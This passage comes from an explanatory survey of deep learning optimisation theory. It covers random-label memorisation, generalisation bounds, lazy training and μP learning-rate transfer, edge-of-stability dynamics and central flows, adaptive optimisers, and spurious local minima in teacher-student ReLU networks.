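By comparison, the 6.7-billion-weight version of the language model GPT-3 has a width of 4,096. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials are too large for practical use and attribute most of the size to a worst-case treatment of the ReLU kink. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) describes such bounds as pessimistic about speed as well as width.

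Experiments suggest that the property the proofs rely on, a gradient large enough to keep lowering the loss, holds more widely than the theorems do. Allen-Zhu and colleagues examined the loss near the path of a standard image network during training on CIFAR-10. The weights moved beyond the region that the theorem covers, but the gradient remained large enough that moving against it lowered the loss. This evidence covers one kind of network and does not explain why the gradient stays large there.

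### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) brought the puzzle that these theorems address to prominence in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. The new labels had no relation to the images, so the networks could fit them only by memorising them. The learning rates and their schedule were the same as for the true labels. The table gives accuracies in percent for training without explicit measures against overfitting, such as penalties on large weights.

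| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The networks trained on random labels did no better on the test images than guessing, which gives 10%. Fitting the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. In the last row, 512 hidden units were almost enough to memorise 50,000 random labels, so the theorems' bounds on width are loose.

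Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels with the settings unchanged. When random noise replaced the CIFAR-10 images, the networks still fitted the data perfectly, and they did so sooner than with real images and random labels. This is possibly because noise images are further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes arbitrary labels easier to assign. This explanation agrees with the kernel calculation above, in which nearly parallel inputs slow the fit.

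In another set of runs, they randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, and the test error rose steadily to 90% as the share of random labels increased. A network can therefore memorise wrong labels and still learn some of the real pattern. Penalising large weights usually did not prevent memorisation, although the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels with this penalty.

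Apart from the required width, the convergence theorems apply to these experiments unchanged. They make assumptions about the inputs but require only that the labels be bounded. The smallest eigenvalue λ₀ depends only on the images, so the guaranteed rate is the same for true and random labels. The theorems also apply to labels from a parity function, which gradient descent can fit on the training examples without learning to predict the labels of other inputs.

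The theorems therefore explain how training reaches low loss, but not why the trained network predicts well on new images. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiments that the reasons optimisation is easy differ from the reasons networks generalise. According to Microsoft Research's *A Deep Learning Theory*, which summarises the work of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, their result covers only the training data.

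The kernel K contains more information than the convergence theorems use. If K is constant, the error along each of its eigenvectors shrinks at a rate set by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the network quickly learns labels that lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Jacot and colleagues therefore suggest stopping training early, before the network fits the slower components. How well this works depends on how the true labels relate to the kernel, and the convergence theorems make no assumption about this relationship.

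### Can older theories explain generalisation?

One classical explanation of good test performance is that the model can represent too few functions to fit noise. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), the random-label result rules this out, because the same networks fit noise and also generalise well on real labels. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that other theories, decades old, never needed this restriction, since they allow a model to represent any function as long as it prefers some functions to others.

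His simplest example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on each term that increases with the power of x. When the data lie on a straight line, the polynomial fits a straight line because the higher terms are penalised more, but it can also fit pure noise perfectly. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, also fits noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still predicts reasonably well on new images, so this behaviour is not unique to neural networks.

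The formal version is a bound on the error on new data from the same distribution. Choose a probability P(h) for every possible trained function h before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

A function h with a short description can have a high probability P(h). If h compresses to C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most about C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

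The bound separates the two cases in the random-label experiment without using the number of weights. Suppose a network fits all 50,000 true labels and compresses to 10,000 bits. With δ = 0.01, its error on new images is at most 26%. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes must contain about 166,000 bits, so it cannot compress below that size. The bound is then 107%, which is no constraint because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

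The bound holds for any P chosen in advance, but it is useful only if P gives high probability to the function that training finds. Wilson's polynomial shows how much this choice matters. In a well-known textbook's analysis, which uses the same prior for every coefficient, the evidence favours a polynomial of intermediate degree. With a prior that shrinks the higher coefficients, the evidence can favour an arbitrarily high degree.

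The bound also takes the trained function as given, so it does not explain why gradient descent on a particular network finds a compressible function when it fits photographs, or why training a convolutional network produces a better one than training a fully connected network. Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, and he lists representation learning among the features that remain distinctive of neural networks.

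### What a lazy network cannot learn

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) introduced the term "lazy training" for runs in which a model behaves like its linear approximation at the starting point. Width can cause this, but so can multiplying the output of almost any model by a large factor, provided the output starts near zero, because tiny changes to the weights are then enough to fit the data. For example, a single hidden unit with f = 10ab, started at a = √2 and b = 0, is as lazy as the earlier network with 100 units. Its K grows by 0.5% during training.

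A lazy network is a linear model whose features are the entries of ∇f(x) at the random start. Training changes how much each feature contributes to the output, but not the features themselves. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) therefore describes infinitely wide networks of this kind as linear models on random features, and as shallow regardless of how many layers they have.

Useful features matter most when a network trained on one task is reused for another. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) tested this on Word2Vec, a method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words that appear near it. In the lazy limit, the lists for large US cities and states were essentially random. In an infinitely wide network with a different scaling, the lists for cities and states formed two separate groups. This second network also outperformed both lazy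 networks and networks of finite width on Word2Vec and on a test of learning new characters from a few examples.

Lazy networks can still make good predictions, but *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that infinite-width limits without feature learning typically do worse than the corresponding finite networks. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also cite their own proof that a three-layer residual network can efficiently learn functions that no kernel method can.

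Training on random labels can change an ordinary network's features in a useful way. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes image networks trained first on random labels and then on fresh images. The first stage sometimes helped the second, and sometimes hurt it because the later layers had become too specialised. The random labels had no pattern, so the networks that benefited must have learned something about the inputs. This benefit is hard to explain with a model whose features are fixed.

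### A scaling in which features change

The lazy limit depends on how the output scales with the width. In the network with m pairs of weights, divide the sum by m, not √m, and multiply the learning rate by m to compensate:

f = (a₁b₁ + … + a_m b_m) / m

With K defined as before, the equations become

df/dt = K(1 − f) and dK/dt = 4f(1 − f)

Starting from f = 0 and K = 2, K now grows by 41% at every width, so the weights change substantially even in an infinitely wide network. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes the same contrast for nonlinear networks. Multiplying the output by 1/√width gives the lazy regime, and multiplying it by 1/width gives feature learning. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* proves that, within a broad family of scalings, every infinite-width limit has either feature learning or fixed-kernel training, but not both.

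For deeper networks, the general version of this scaling is the maximal update parametrisation, or μP. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) defines it by three requirements. As the width grows, the inputs to each layer's nonlinear function must have a stable size at the start of training, and the output and the features must have a stable size during training. For a network with d inputs and two hidden layers of width m, trained with plain gradient descent, *Tensor Programs V* (2022) gives these settings.

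| Weights | Starting variance, standard | Starting variance, μP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 1/d | 1/d | η | ηm |
| Between hidden layers | 1/m | 1/m | η | η |
| Last hidden layer to output | 1/m | 1/m² | η | η/m |

With the standard settings, one training step can change the output of the two-layer linear network far too much when the network is wide. The output is the sum of m products of a first-layer weight, with variance 1, and a second-layer weight, with variance 1/m. One step with learning rate 1 changes each second-layer weight in proportion to the matching first-layer weight. The output therefore changes in proportion to the sum of the squared first-layer weights, which is about m. At a width of 10,000, a single step can change the output by 10,000 times the error. Dividing the learning rate for all weights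 by m prevents this, but then the first-layer weights hardly change. In a large language model, the same reduction would leave the word representations almost untrained.

### Choosing the learning rate on a small model

Training a large model repeatedly to find the best learning rate is expensive. Under μP, the search can be done on a narrow network, because its best learning rate should also be close to the best for a wide one. *Tensor Programs V* tested this on fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. With the standard settings, the best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192, and the best value for the narrowest network gave very poor results on the widest. With μP, the best learning rate stayed the same across these widths.

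A larger test used the 6.7-billion-weight GPT-3. The researchers reduced the width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million weights, searched for good settings on the small model and used them on the large one. The search took 7% as much computation as training the large model once. The resulting model had a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a model trained with the original GPT-3 settings, and performed comparably to a published model twice its size. The comparison is imperfect because the two models, by mistake, encoded word positions differently. The μP model also ran at higher numerical precision because it kept diverging at the lower one.

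On the language model BERT, the same approach gave a lower test loss than the published settings, whereas copying the small model's settings without μP made training diverge.

*Tensor Programs V* excludes settings that control overfitting, such as penalties on large weights, from the transfer because their best values depend on the size of the dataset as well as the model. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports recent findings that the transfer works mainly early in training, and that longer runs need changes to weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), which trains networks to approximate calculations in particle physics, found that the method worked as width and depth grew, but that the transfer became unstable for very large networks.

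The transfer has also not yet been proved for general networks. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) notes that, for a two-layer linear network with a single training example, the equations under μP do not depend on the width, as in the calculation above. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) covers deeper linear networks whose input and output layers stay fixed.

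Transferring the best learning rate from a small model to a large one is useful because the large model reaches a lower loss in practice. The best learning rate is nearly the same for both, so it must stop changing much at a far smaller width than the function the network learns. A proof that the transfer works would also have to explain why this happens, which *Tensor Programs V* leaves as an open question.

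## Ordinary networks at practical learning rates

Most of the convergence proofs so far assume gradient flow, or a learning rate so small that every step lowers the loss. In practice people choose much larger learning rates, because these reach a low loss in far fewer steps. Classical optimisation theory predicts that training will fail above a certain learning rate. Ordinary networks train at that limit, and since 2021 researchers have worked out much of why they do not diverge.

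### The threshold for a quadratic

On a quadratic loss, as in the analysis of saddles, each step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue S by 1 − ηS. If S is positive, the displacement shrinks exactly when

S < 2/η

Above this threshold it changes sign and grows at every step, as it did for 5x² with η = 0.3. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, give the example of a quadratic with eigenvalues 20 and 1. With η = 0.09 the factors are −0.8 and 0.91, and gradient descent converges. With η = 0.11 they are −1.2 and 0.89, so gradient descent diverges along the steep direction and converges along the shallow one.

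For a general loss, the corresponding result is the descent lemma. If the sharpness is at most ℓ everywhere, one step satisfies

new loss ≤ old loss − η(1 − ηℓ/2)‖∇L‖²

The loss therefore falls at every step if η is below 2/ℓ, and the guaranteed fall is largest at η = 1/ℓ. A neural network's sharpness changes as its weights change. Successful training would be easy to explain if the sharpness stayed below 2/η throughout.

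### Sharpness rises to the threshold and stays there

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring the sharpness during full-batch training, in which every step uses all the training examples. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units and learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With the squared loss and η = 2/600, the sharpness rose almost continuously but stayed below the threshold of 600 until the network fitted 99% of the images. They called this rise progressive sharpening.

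With η = 0.01 the threshold is 200, and the sharpness reached it partway through training. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The oscillations grew as they would on a quadratic, and after about 215 steps they made the loss jump. The loss then came down again and kept falling unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues called this state the edge of stability.

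The learning rate determines where the sharpness stops rising. In one run, the learning rate η was 2/200 until the sharpness had settled, and was then cut to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new threshold of 300.

The same behaviour appeared in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks trained on the 5,000 images, in deep linear networks, and in a Transformer (the architecture of most language models) trained on the text dataset WikiText-2. It also occurs with momentum, which adds a fixed fraction of the previous step to each new one. Momentum raises the threshold (to 3.8/η when the fraction is 0.9), and the sharpness rises to the new threshold.

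There are exceptions. With the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, the sharpness typically drops at the end of training. Wider networks sharpen less, which fits the lazy regime, where the Hessian barely changes. Sharpness also rises less in shallow networks and on easy tasks.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues approximated gradient flow on a VGG network, a standard image classifier, using the full CIFAR-10 dataset, and saw the sharpness rise from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 to keep the sharpness under the threshold throughout, and would take at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, for which the threshold is 12.5, the network finished training in 329 steps.

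Proofs that the loss falls at every step therefore cannot describe training at such rates. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues make this point about Allen-Zhu and colleagues' theorem for very wide networks. In many but not all of the networks, gradient descent stayed close to the gradient flow path until the sharpness reached 2/η, then departed from it.

### An unstable minimum of the two-number loss

The loss ½(ab − 1)² shows how gradient descent can recover from an unstable region. At a minimum (a, 1/a), the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and a² + 1/a², and the larger one is the sharpness. With η = 0.4, the stability threshold 2/η is 5. The minimum (2, ½) has sharpness 4.25 and is stable, and a small error there shrinks to 0.7 times its size at each step. The minimum (3, ⅓) has sharpness 9.11 and is unstable. The table shows gradient descent starting very close to this unstable minimum.

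| Step | (a, b) | Loss | a² − b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3.00, 0.34) | 0.0002 | 8.88 |
| 2 | (3.00, 0.38) | 0.0097 | 8.88 |
| 4 | (3.01, 0.65) | 0.46 | 8.66 |
| 5 | (2.76, −0.51) | 2.91 | 7.37 |
| 6 | (2.27, 2.15) | 7.56 | 0.52 |
| 7 | (−1.08, −1.38) | 0.12 | −0.73 |
| 8 | (−0.81, −1.17) | 0.0014 | −0.71 |

The loss grows more than 30,000-fold and then collapses. The run ends at about (−0.84, −1.19), where the sharpness is 2.12.

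Gradient flow would conserve a² − b², but at this learning rate the large swings in ab shrink it. At a minimum, where ab = 1, the sharpness is √((a² − b²)² + 4), so a smaller a² − b² means a flatter minimum. The instability therefore moves the weights to a region flat enough for gradient descent to be stable at this learning rate.

In this example the sharpness ended far below the threshold of 5, whereas in neural networks it ends close to the threshold. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, point out that matrix factorisation and two-layer networks often leave a larger gap of this kind. They constructed another simple function on which the final sharpness provably lies just below 2/η.

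### Self-stabilisation

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) showed that a similar mechanism operates in almost any smooth loss. Its analysis adds the third-order term to the classical quadratic approximation of the loss.

Let w be a point in the middle of the oscillation, u the sharpest direction (a vector of length 1) and x the current displacement along it. Expanding the gradient around w gives

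∇L(w + xu) = ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S + smaller terms

The second term produces the oscillation. The third is ½x²∇S, where S = uᵀHu is the sharpness and the gradient is taken with respect to w. A gradient descent step from w + xu therefore includes a step of −½ηx²∇S, which lowers the sharpness. The second term changes sign when x does, so it largely cancels over two steps, while the third keeps its sign and its effect accumulates.

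To follow the process, let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Damian and colleagues derive the approximate rules

x ← −(1 + ηy)x and y ← y + η(α − ½βx²)

where α = −∇L · ∇S is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness and β = ‖∇S‖². These rules produce a cycle:

1. While x is small, y rises steadily at the rate ηα, which is progressive sharpening.
2. Once y is positive, each step enlarges the oscillation.
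3. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the third-order term outweighs the sharpening and y starts to fall.
4. When y becomes negative, the oscillation shrinks, and the cycle begins again.

In continuous time, these are the equations of a predator-prey model, in which foxes multiply when rabbits are plentiful and then eat so many that both decline. A conserved quantity keeps the cycles bounded. With α = β = 1, for example, a cycle that starts at x = 0.1 and y = 0 reaches a maximum x of 3.8 and a maximum |y| of 2.1. Starting at x = 0.01 instead raises these maxima to only 5.0 and 3.0.

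Damian and colleagues proved that gradient descent stays close to the path it would follow if the sharpness were constrained to stay at or below 2/η. The loss along that path falls at every step, and the oscillation adds only a bounded amount to it. The theorem assumes that a single direction is unstable, that ordinary training raises the sharpness, and that the higher derivatives are well behaved in directions other than the sharpest. It covers a limited number of steps, so it does not prove convergence over a whole run.

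In their experiments, the predictions matched the measured loss, sharpness and distance from the constrained path for small fully connected and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images and for a two-layer Transformer on SST2, a dataset of sentences. The bound on the fourth derivative failed in some runs, especially with the logistic loss, and those runs needed a more general version of the equations.

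### The central flow

In real training, several directions often become unstable at once, and their oscillations interact chaotically. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) look for a smooth path, the central flow, that describes the average position of the weights without following each oscillation.

With one unstable direction, write the weights as w + xu, where w is now the average position. The average of x is zero. Let σ² be the average of x². Averaging the expansion of the gradient removes the term xSu and leaves ∇L + ½σ²∇S, so the average position should follow

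dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where a unit of time is one gradient descent step. The size of the oscillation is still unknown. By the chain rule, the sharpness changes at the rate

dS/dt = ∇S · dw/dt = η(α − ½β σ²)

with α and β as before. In experiments the sharpness stays near 2/η, so they require dS/dt = 0, which gives σ² = 2α/β. This is also the value of x² at which the sharpness neither rises nor falls in the rules of Damian and colleagues. Substituting it gives

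dw/dt = −ηg, where g = ∇L − (∇L · ∇S / ‖∇S‖²)∇S

The vector g is the gradient with its component along ∇S removed. Since g is perpendicular to ∇S, the loss changes at the rate

dL/dt = ∇L · dw/dt = −η‖g‖²

This rate is never positive, so the loss never rises along the central flow. It falls more slowly than under gradient flow, where the rate is −η‖∇L‖². For example, if the angle between −∇L and ∇S is 60°, the loss falls at three quarters of the gradient flow rate.

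The recorded loss is higher because the actual weights sit on the walls of the valley. An oscillation of average square σ² in a direction with curvature 2/η adds σ²/η to the average loss. The uneven training curve is therefore the sum of a part that steadily falls and a part due to the oscillation, so it can rise while training makes progress.

The flow can still stop at a positive loss. If ∇L points along ∇S, then g is zero even though ∇L is not, and the loss cannot fall without increasing the sharpness. The analysis therefore explains why training at a high learning rate does not diverge, but not why it reaches a low loss.

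In this description, the learning rate sets both the speed of movement and the region of weights that the flow can enter, since the flow must keep the sharpness at or below 2/η. In the VGG example, the higher rate confined training to regions with sharpness around 12.5 but let it cross them much faster.

### How well the flow matches real training

Cohen, Damian and colleagues compared the central flow with full-batch gradient descent on six architectures, starting both from the same weights. They used a subset of CIFAR-10 for a convolutional network, a residual network and a Vision Transformer, and a synthetic sorting task for an LSTM, a Transformer and Mamba.

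Gradient descent generally stayed close to the central flow, while its distance from gradient flow kept growing. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve. For the Vision Transformer with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached its threshold at about step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached it at about step 3,600. The version of the central flow for any number of unstable directions correctly predicted the average squared size of the oscillation in each of three directions at once.

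The match between the flow and real training gets worse as the learning rate increases. Very high rates sometimes make real training diverge in the middle of a run, which the flow never does. Large spikes in the gradient and kinks in the network, such as those of ReLU units, also make the flow less accurate. Its predictions are often better for the squared loss than for cross-entropy. The networks were small because computing the flow requires repeatedly estimating the Hessian's largest eigenvalues and their gradients.

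The derivation is not rigorous. It assumes that the oscillations are fast compared with everything else, and it relies on experiments to establish that the sharpness stays at 2/η. Cohen (2026) labels the steps "Not rigorous!" on the slides of *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*. The support for the flow comes from its numerical predictions, which are fairly demanding tests because the formula for σ² has no adjustable constants.

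### Mini-batches

Practical training uses mini-batches, and there the sharpness does not settle at 2/η. It stays lower, and smaller batches make it lower still. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, identified a different quantity that does settle at 2/η. For a mini-batch B with loss L_B, gradient g_B and Hessian H_B, they define

batch sharpness = average of (g_Bᵀ H_B g_B) / average of ‖g_B‖²

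where both averages run over the possible mini-batches. This measures the curvature that each step meets on its own mini-batch's loss.

Suppose there are two training examples, with losses ½x² and ½ · 9x². The full-batch curvature is 5, and the batch sharpness with one example per step is (1 · 1 + 81 · 9)/(1 + 81) ≈ 8.9. At η = 0.25, the threshold 2/η is 8. Full-batch gradient descent converges, but single-example steps multiply x by 0.75 or −1.25 at random, so the average of x² over many runs grows by about 6% per step.

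In experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there for every batch size tested. Mini-batch gradients are noisy and keep the weights moving even in a flat valley, so oscillation alone is not good evidence of an edge of stability. Andreyev and Beneventano therefore changed the settings during training. Raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch made the loss shoot up if batch sharpness had already reached 2/η, but only produced larger fluctuations before then.

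Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why the ordinary sharpness is lower. They add noise of variance s² to the gradient along the sharpest direction. At equilibrium, the average of x² must still be 2α/β, so that the sharpness does not drift, and it must also satisfy

average x² = (1 + ηy)² × average x² + η²s²

The noise enlarges the oscillation at every step, so the factor (1 + ηy)² has to be less than 1 to compensate, which means that y is negative. Solving for small y gives

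sharpness ≈ 2/η − ηβs²/(4α)

Halving the batch size roughly doubles s², and so doubles the gap below 2/η if α and β stay the same. Liao and colleagues report that the formula agreed with measured gaps for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10. They also prove a mini-batch version of Damian and colleagues' theorem, again for one unstable direction and with bounded noise. Extending the central flow to mini-batches is harder, because it is not clear that mini-batch training oscillates around a single smooth path.

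### What a large learning rate gains

A small learning rate sometimes reduces the loss provably more slowly than a large one. *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (Wu, Wang and Fazel, 2025) reviews proofs for logistic regression, a linear classifier with a convex loss, on examples that a plane can separate. On some such datasets, if the loss falls at every step, it cannot shrink faster than 1/t after t steps. If the learning rate is set in proportion to the planned number of steps T, the loss oscillates at first but ends at about 1/T², ignoring logarithmic factors.

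This is possible because, for inputs of length at most 1, the curvature of the logistic loss is never greater than the loss itself. Once the loss is small enough, even a very high learning rate η is below the stability threshold. Training is unstable for a number of steps roughly proportional to η, then makes fast, stable progress. This cannot happen on a quadratic, because its curvature is the same everywhere.

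A small penalty on large weights gives the loss a finite minimum, and large steps still help. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. Gradient descent takes a number of steps proportional to κ at a stable learning rate, but only about √κ at a suitable unstable one. For κ = 10,000, that is 100 steps instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. Nesterov's momentum, the classical way to speed up gradient descent, gives the same improvement.

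Large learning rates may also lead to simpler solutions. Wu and colleagues show a two-layer ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units fitted to 30 noisy points. The fitted curve has fewer straight pieces when the learning rate is larger. They also present a proof for products of two matrices fitted to random measurements, as in the work of Gunasekar and colleagues. With enough measurements, every perfect solution with the minimum average curvature is the true low-rank matrix. The theorem does not show that gradient descent finds these solutions.

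The general link between flatness and good predictions is disputed. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that very flat minima can also overfit. Minima that differ in sharpness can make the same predictions. In the two-number problem, the network computes f(x) = x at both (3, ⅓) and (1, 1), but the sharpness is 9.11 at the first and 2 at the second. According to the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*, Lawrence Wang and Stephen Roberts (2026) propose that the sharpest directions rotate during periods of instability, and that this pushes training towards flatter regions.

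Self-stabilisation may also explain why it helps to raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training, a common practice called warm-up. A high initial rate can throw the weights far away, as in the run from (3, 0.34), or make them diverge. Damian and colleagues suggest that small increases each lower the sharpness a little, until training is stable at the high rate.

### Adaptive optimisers

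Many networks, including most language models, train with Adam or a close variant. Adam combines momentum with a separate step size for each weight. RMSProp, which is the same method without momentum, keeps a running average ν of each weight's squared gradient and divides the learning rate by √ν, so weights with large gradients take smaller steps.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues first analysed a simplified version with one ν for the whole network, which averages ‖∇L‖². Its effective step size is η/√ν, so the oscillations begin when ηS/√ν exceeds 2. They lower this quantity in two ways. As in gradient descent, they reduce S. They also enlarge the gradient and hence ν, which shortens the steps. At the edge of stability, ηS/√ν therefore hovers around 2, and the effective step size is

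η/√ν = 2/S

The largest stable step size for gradient descent at the current weights is 2 divided by the sharpness. The optimiser reaches this step size without computing the Hessian. If the sharpness drops from 100 to 50, the step size doubles from 0.02 to 0.04.

The learning rate η does not appear on the right-hand side. At the edge of stability, it controls only how strongly the oscillations push the sharpness down. A higher η often slows progress at first, but it moves the weights into flatter regions, where steps can be longer. To test this explanation, Cohen, Damian and colleagues ran a flow with the same step-size rule but no push towards lower sharpness. This flow was faster at first but slower in the long run.

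The full RMSProp has one step size per weight, and its central flow leads to a similar result. After ν has adjusted to the current weights, the step sizes solve a convex optimisation problem, minimising the sum of their inverses subject to training being stable. Minimising this sum favours long steps. If the loss has curvature 100 for one weight and 1 for another, gradient descent needs a rate below 0.02 for both, whereas the solution here gives the steep weight a step size of 0.02 and the shallow one 2.

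The actual problem contains another term that favours slower progress and weakens as η increases. In their experiments, RMSProp's step sizes usually, but not always, reduced the loss faster than the best stable gradient descent step, and removing the extra term improved them further. Damian (2026), in *Understanding Adaptive Optimizers with Central Flows*, summarises the behaviour as taking the largest steps possible while avoiding regions that force smaller ones.

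### What remains unexplained

All these analyses assume progressive sharpening. If α were negative, ordinary training would lower the sharpness and the threshold would not matter. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they did not know why the sharpness rises, and the central-flow work still describes the rise as theoretically unexplained. Damian and colleagues mention a proof for a two-layer network as partial progress. Width, depth and task difficulty all influence sharpening, which suggests that the explanation depends on the network and the data. The third-order expansion represents these only through a few derivatives of the loss.

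It is also unclear why gradient flow approximates gradient descent so well before the sharpness reaches 2/η. The known bounds on the distance between the two grow exponentially with time, far faster than the distance observed in experiments.

Adam's success on language models is also unexplained. The central flows cover full-batch training without momentum on small networks, whereas language models are trained with momentum on mini-batches. Mini-batch noise is probably not the main reason for Adam's advantage, because in experiments cited by Cohen, Damian and colleagues, the advantage of adaptive methods grew with the batch size. The two-weight example shows that a wide spread of curvatures across the weights would give RMSProp an advantage, but not that this is why Adam does better on language models. Wu and colleagues list the effect of large steps in Adam among the open problems.

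Even less theory exists for Muon. The analysis described under matrix completion covers only a simplified version of the optimiser on deep linear networks and does not explain why Muon does better than plain gradient descent on language models.

The central flow also treats the loss as a black box. It relates the learning rate to a penalty on sharpness, but Cohen, Damian and colleagues note that it does not explain how this penalty affects what the network learns, or which layers cause the sharpness to rise and fall.

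## Problems on which gradient descent fails

Like the central flow, real training can stop at a positive loss, even when a perfect solution exists and training examples are unlimited.

### Copying a network of the same size

A clean way to test this is to let one network, the teacher, produce the desired outputs and train another, the student, to reproduce them. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, used teachers with k ReLU units,

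f*(x) = σ(v₁·x) + σ(v₂·x) + … + σ(v_k·x)

where the vectors v are perpendicular and have length 1. The student has the same form, with n units and trainable vectors w. The inputs are Gaussian and the loss is the exact average over all possible inputs, so there is no sampling error. If n is at least k, copying the teacher's vectors gives zero loss.

For each pair of sizes up to 20, the table shows the share of 1,000 gradient descent runs that ended at a local minimum that is not global. Each run started from a random point and used a step size of η = 0.1.

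| Teacher units | Student of the same size | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0 |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0 |

With 20 units on each side, 94% of runs got stuck. No run got stuck with five or fewer units on each side.

A run stops where the gradient is tiny but not exactly zero, so Safran and Shamir had to prove that a true minimum lies nearby. Let ε be the size of the gradient at the stopping point, λ the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian and B a bound on the third derivatives. At distance t in any direction, the loss exceeds its value at the stopping point by at least

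t(λt/2 − Bt²/6 − ε)

If ε is small enough, this is positive at some small t. The loss is then higher everywhere on a small sphere than at its centre, so the sphere encloses a local minimum. For six units, λ is at least 0.0046, the minimum lies within about a ten-millionth of the stopping point, and its loss is about 0.025. Because the curvature is positive in every direction, gradient descent reaches this minimum from a whole region of starting points, and the strict-saddle theorem does not rule this out.

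The students stuck in these minima still reproduced more than 97% of the variation in the teacher's output. Their average losses were 0.02 to 0.04, whereas the best constant prediction has a loss of about 0.17k for k units, which is 1.02 for six units and 3.4 for twenty.

### A unit that points the wrong way

At the six-unit minimum, five student units each nearly match a different teacher unit, with a component of 0.99 along it. The sixth points roughly opposite to the remaining teacher unit, with a component of −0.60 along its direction. The other five each have a component of 0.31 along that direction, which partly makes up for the error.

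Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, found that this pattern is general. The other units compensate for the reversed unit, which cancels the gradient that would turn it round. The minima form families by the number of reversed units, and each family has its own loss. In 10,000 simulated runs with 17 units in both the student and the teacher, the final losses clustered at these predicted values. The clusters remained with one extra student unit, but with two, nearly all the runs ended close to zero loss.

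Extra units help because a student unit can be replaced with two identical copies that share its weight, without changing the network's output. The copies can then move apart, which may lower the loss in a way that was impossible for a single unit. If it does, the old minimum becomes a saddle. Huang and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that adding a few units has this effect on some of the minima, but they also report that minima with more reversed units can survive.

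Extra width does not always remove bad local minima. In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) constructed a teacher network with two inputs and three ReLU units for which a bad local minimum exists at every student width from three upwards. With two inputs, the student's units at any critical point with positive output weights point in at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has units. For this teacher the limit is six directions, even if the student has a thousand units.

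A different change to the network removes the bad minima. The ReLU function is a sum of two simpler ones,

σ(z) = ½|z| + ½z

so the loss splits into an error in the absolute-value part and an error in the linear part. A reversed unit gets the absolute-value part right, because |−z| = |z|, and the linear part wrong. To correct the linear part it would have to turn round, which makes the absolute-value part worse on the way. A linear skip connection, a direct path from input to output with its own trainable weights, can correct the linear part separately. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that with this connection every local minimum with non-negative output weights has zero loss. The theorem assumes that the teacher's vectors lie in a plane, that its output weights are positive and that the student is at least as wide. They checked the proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

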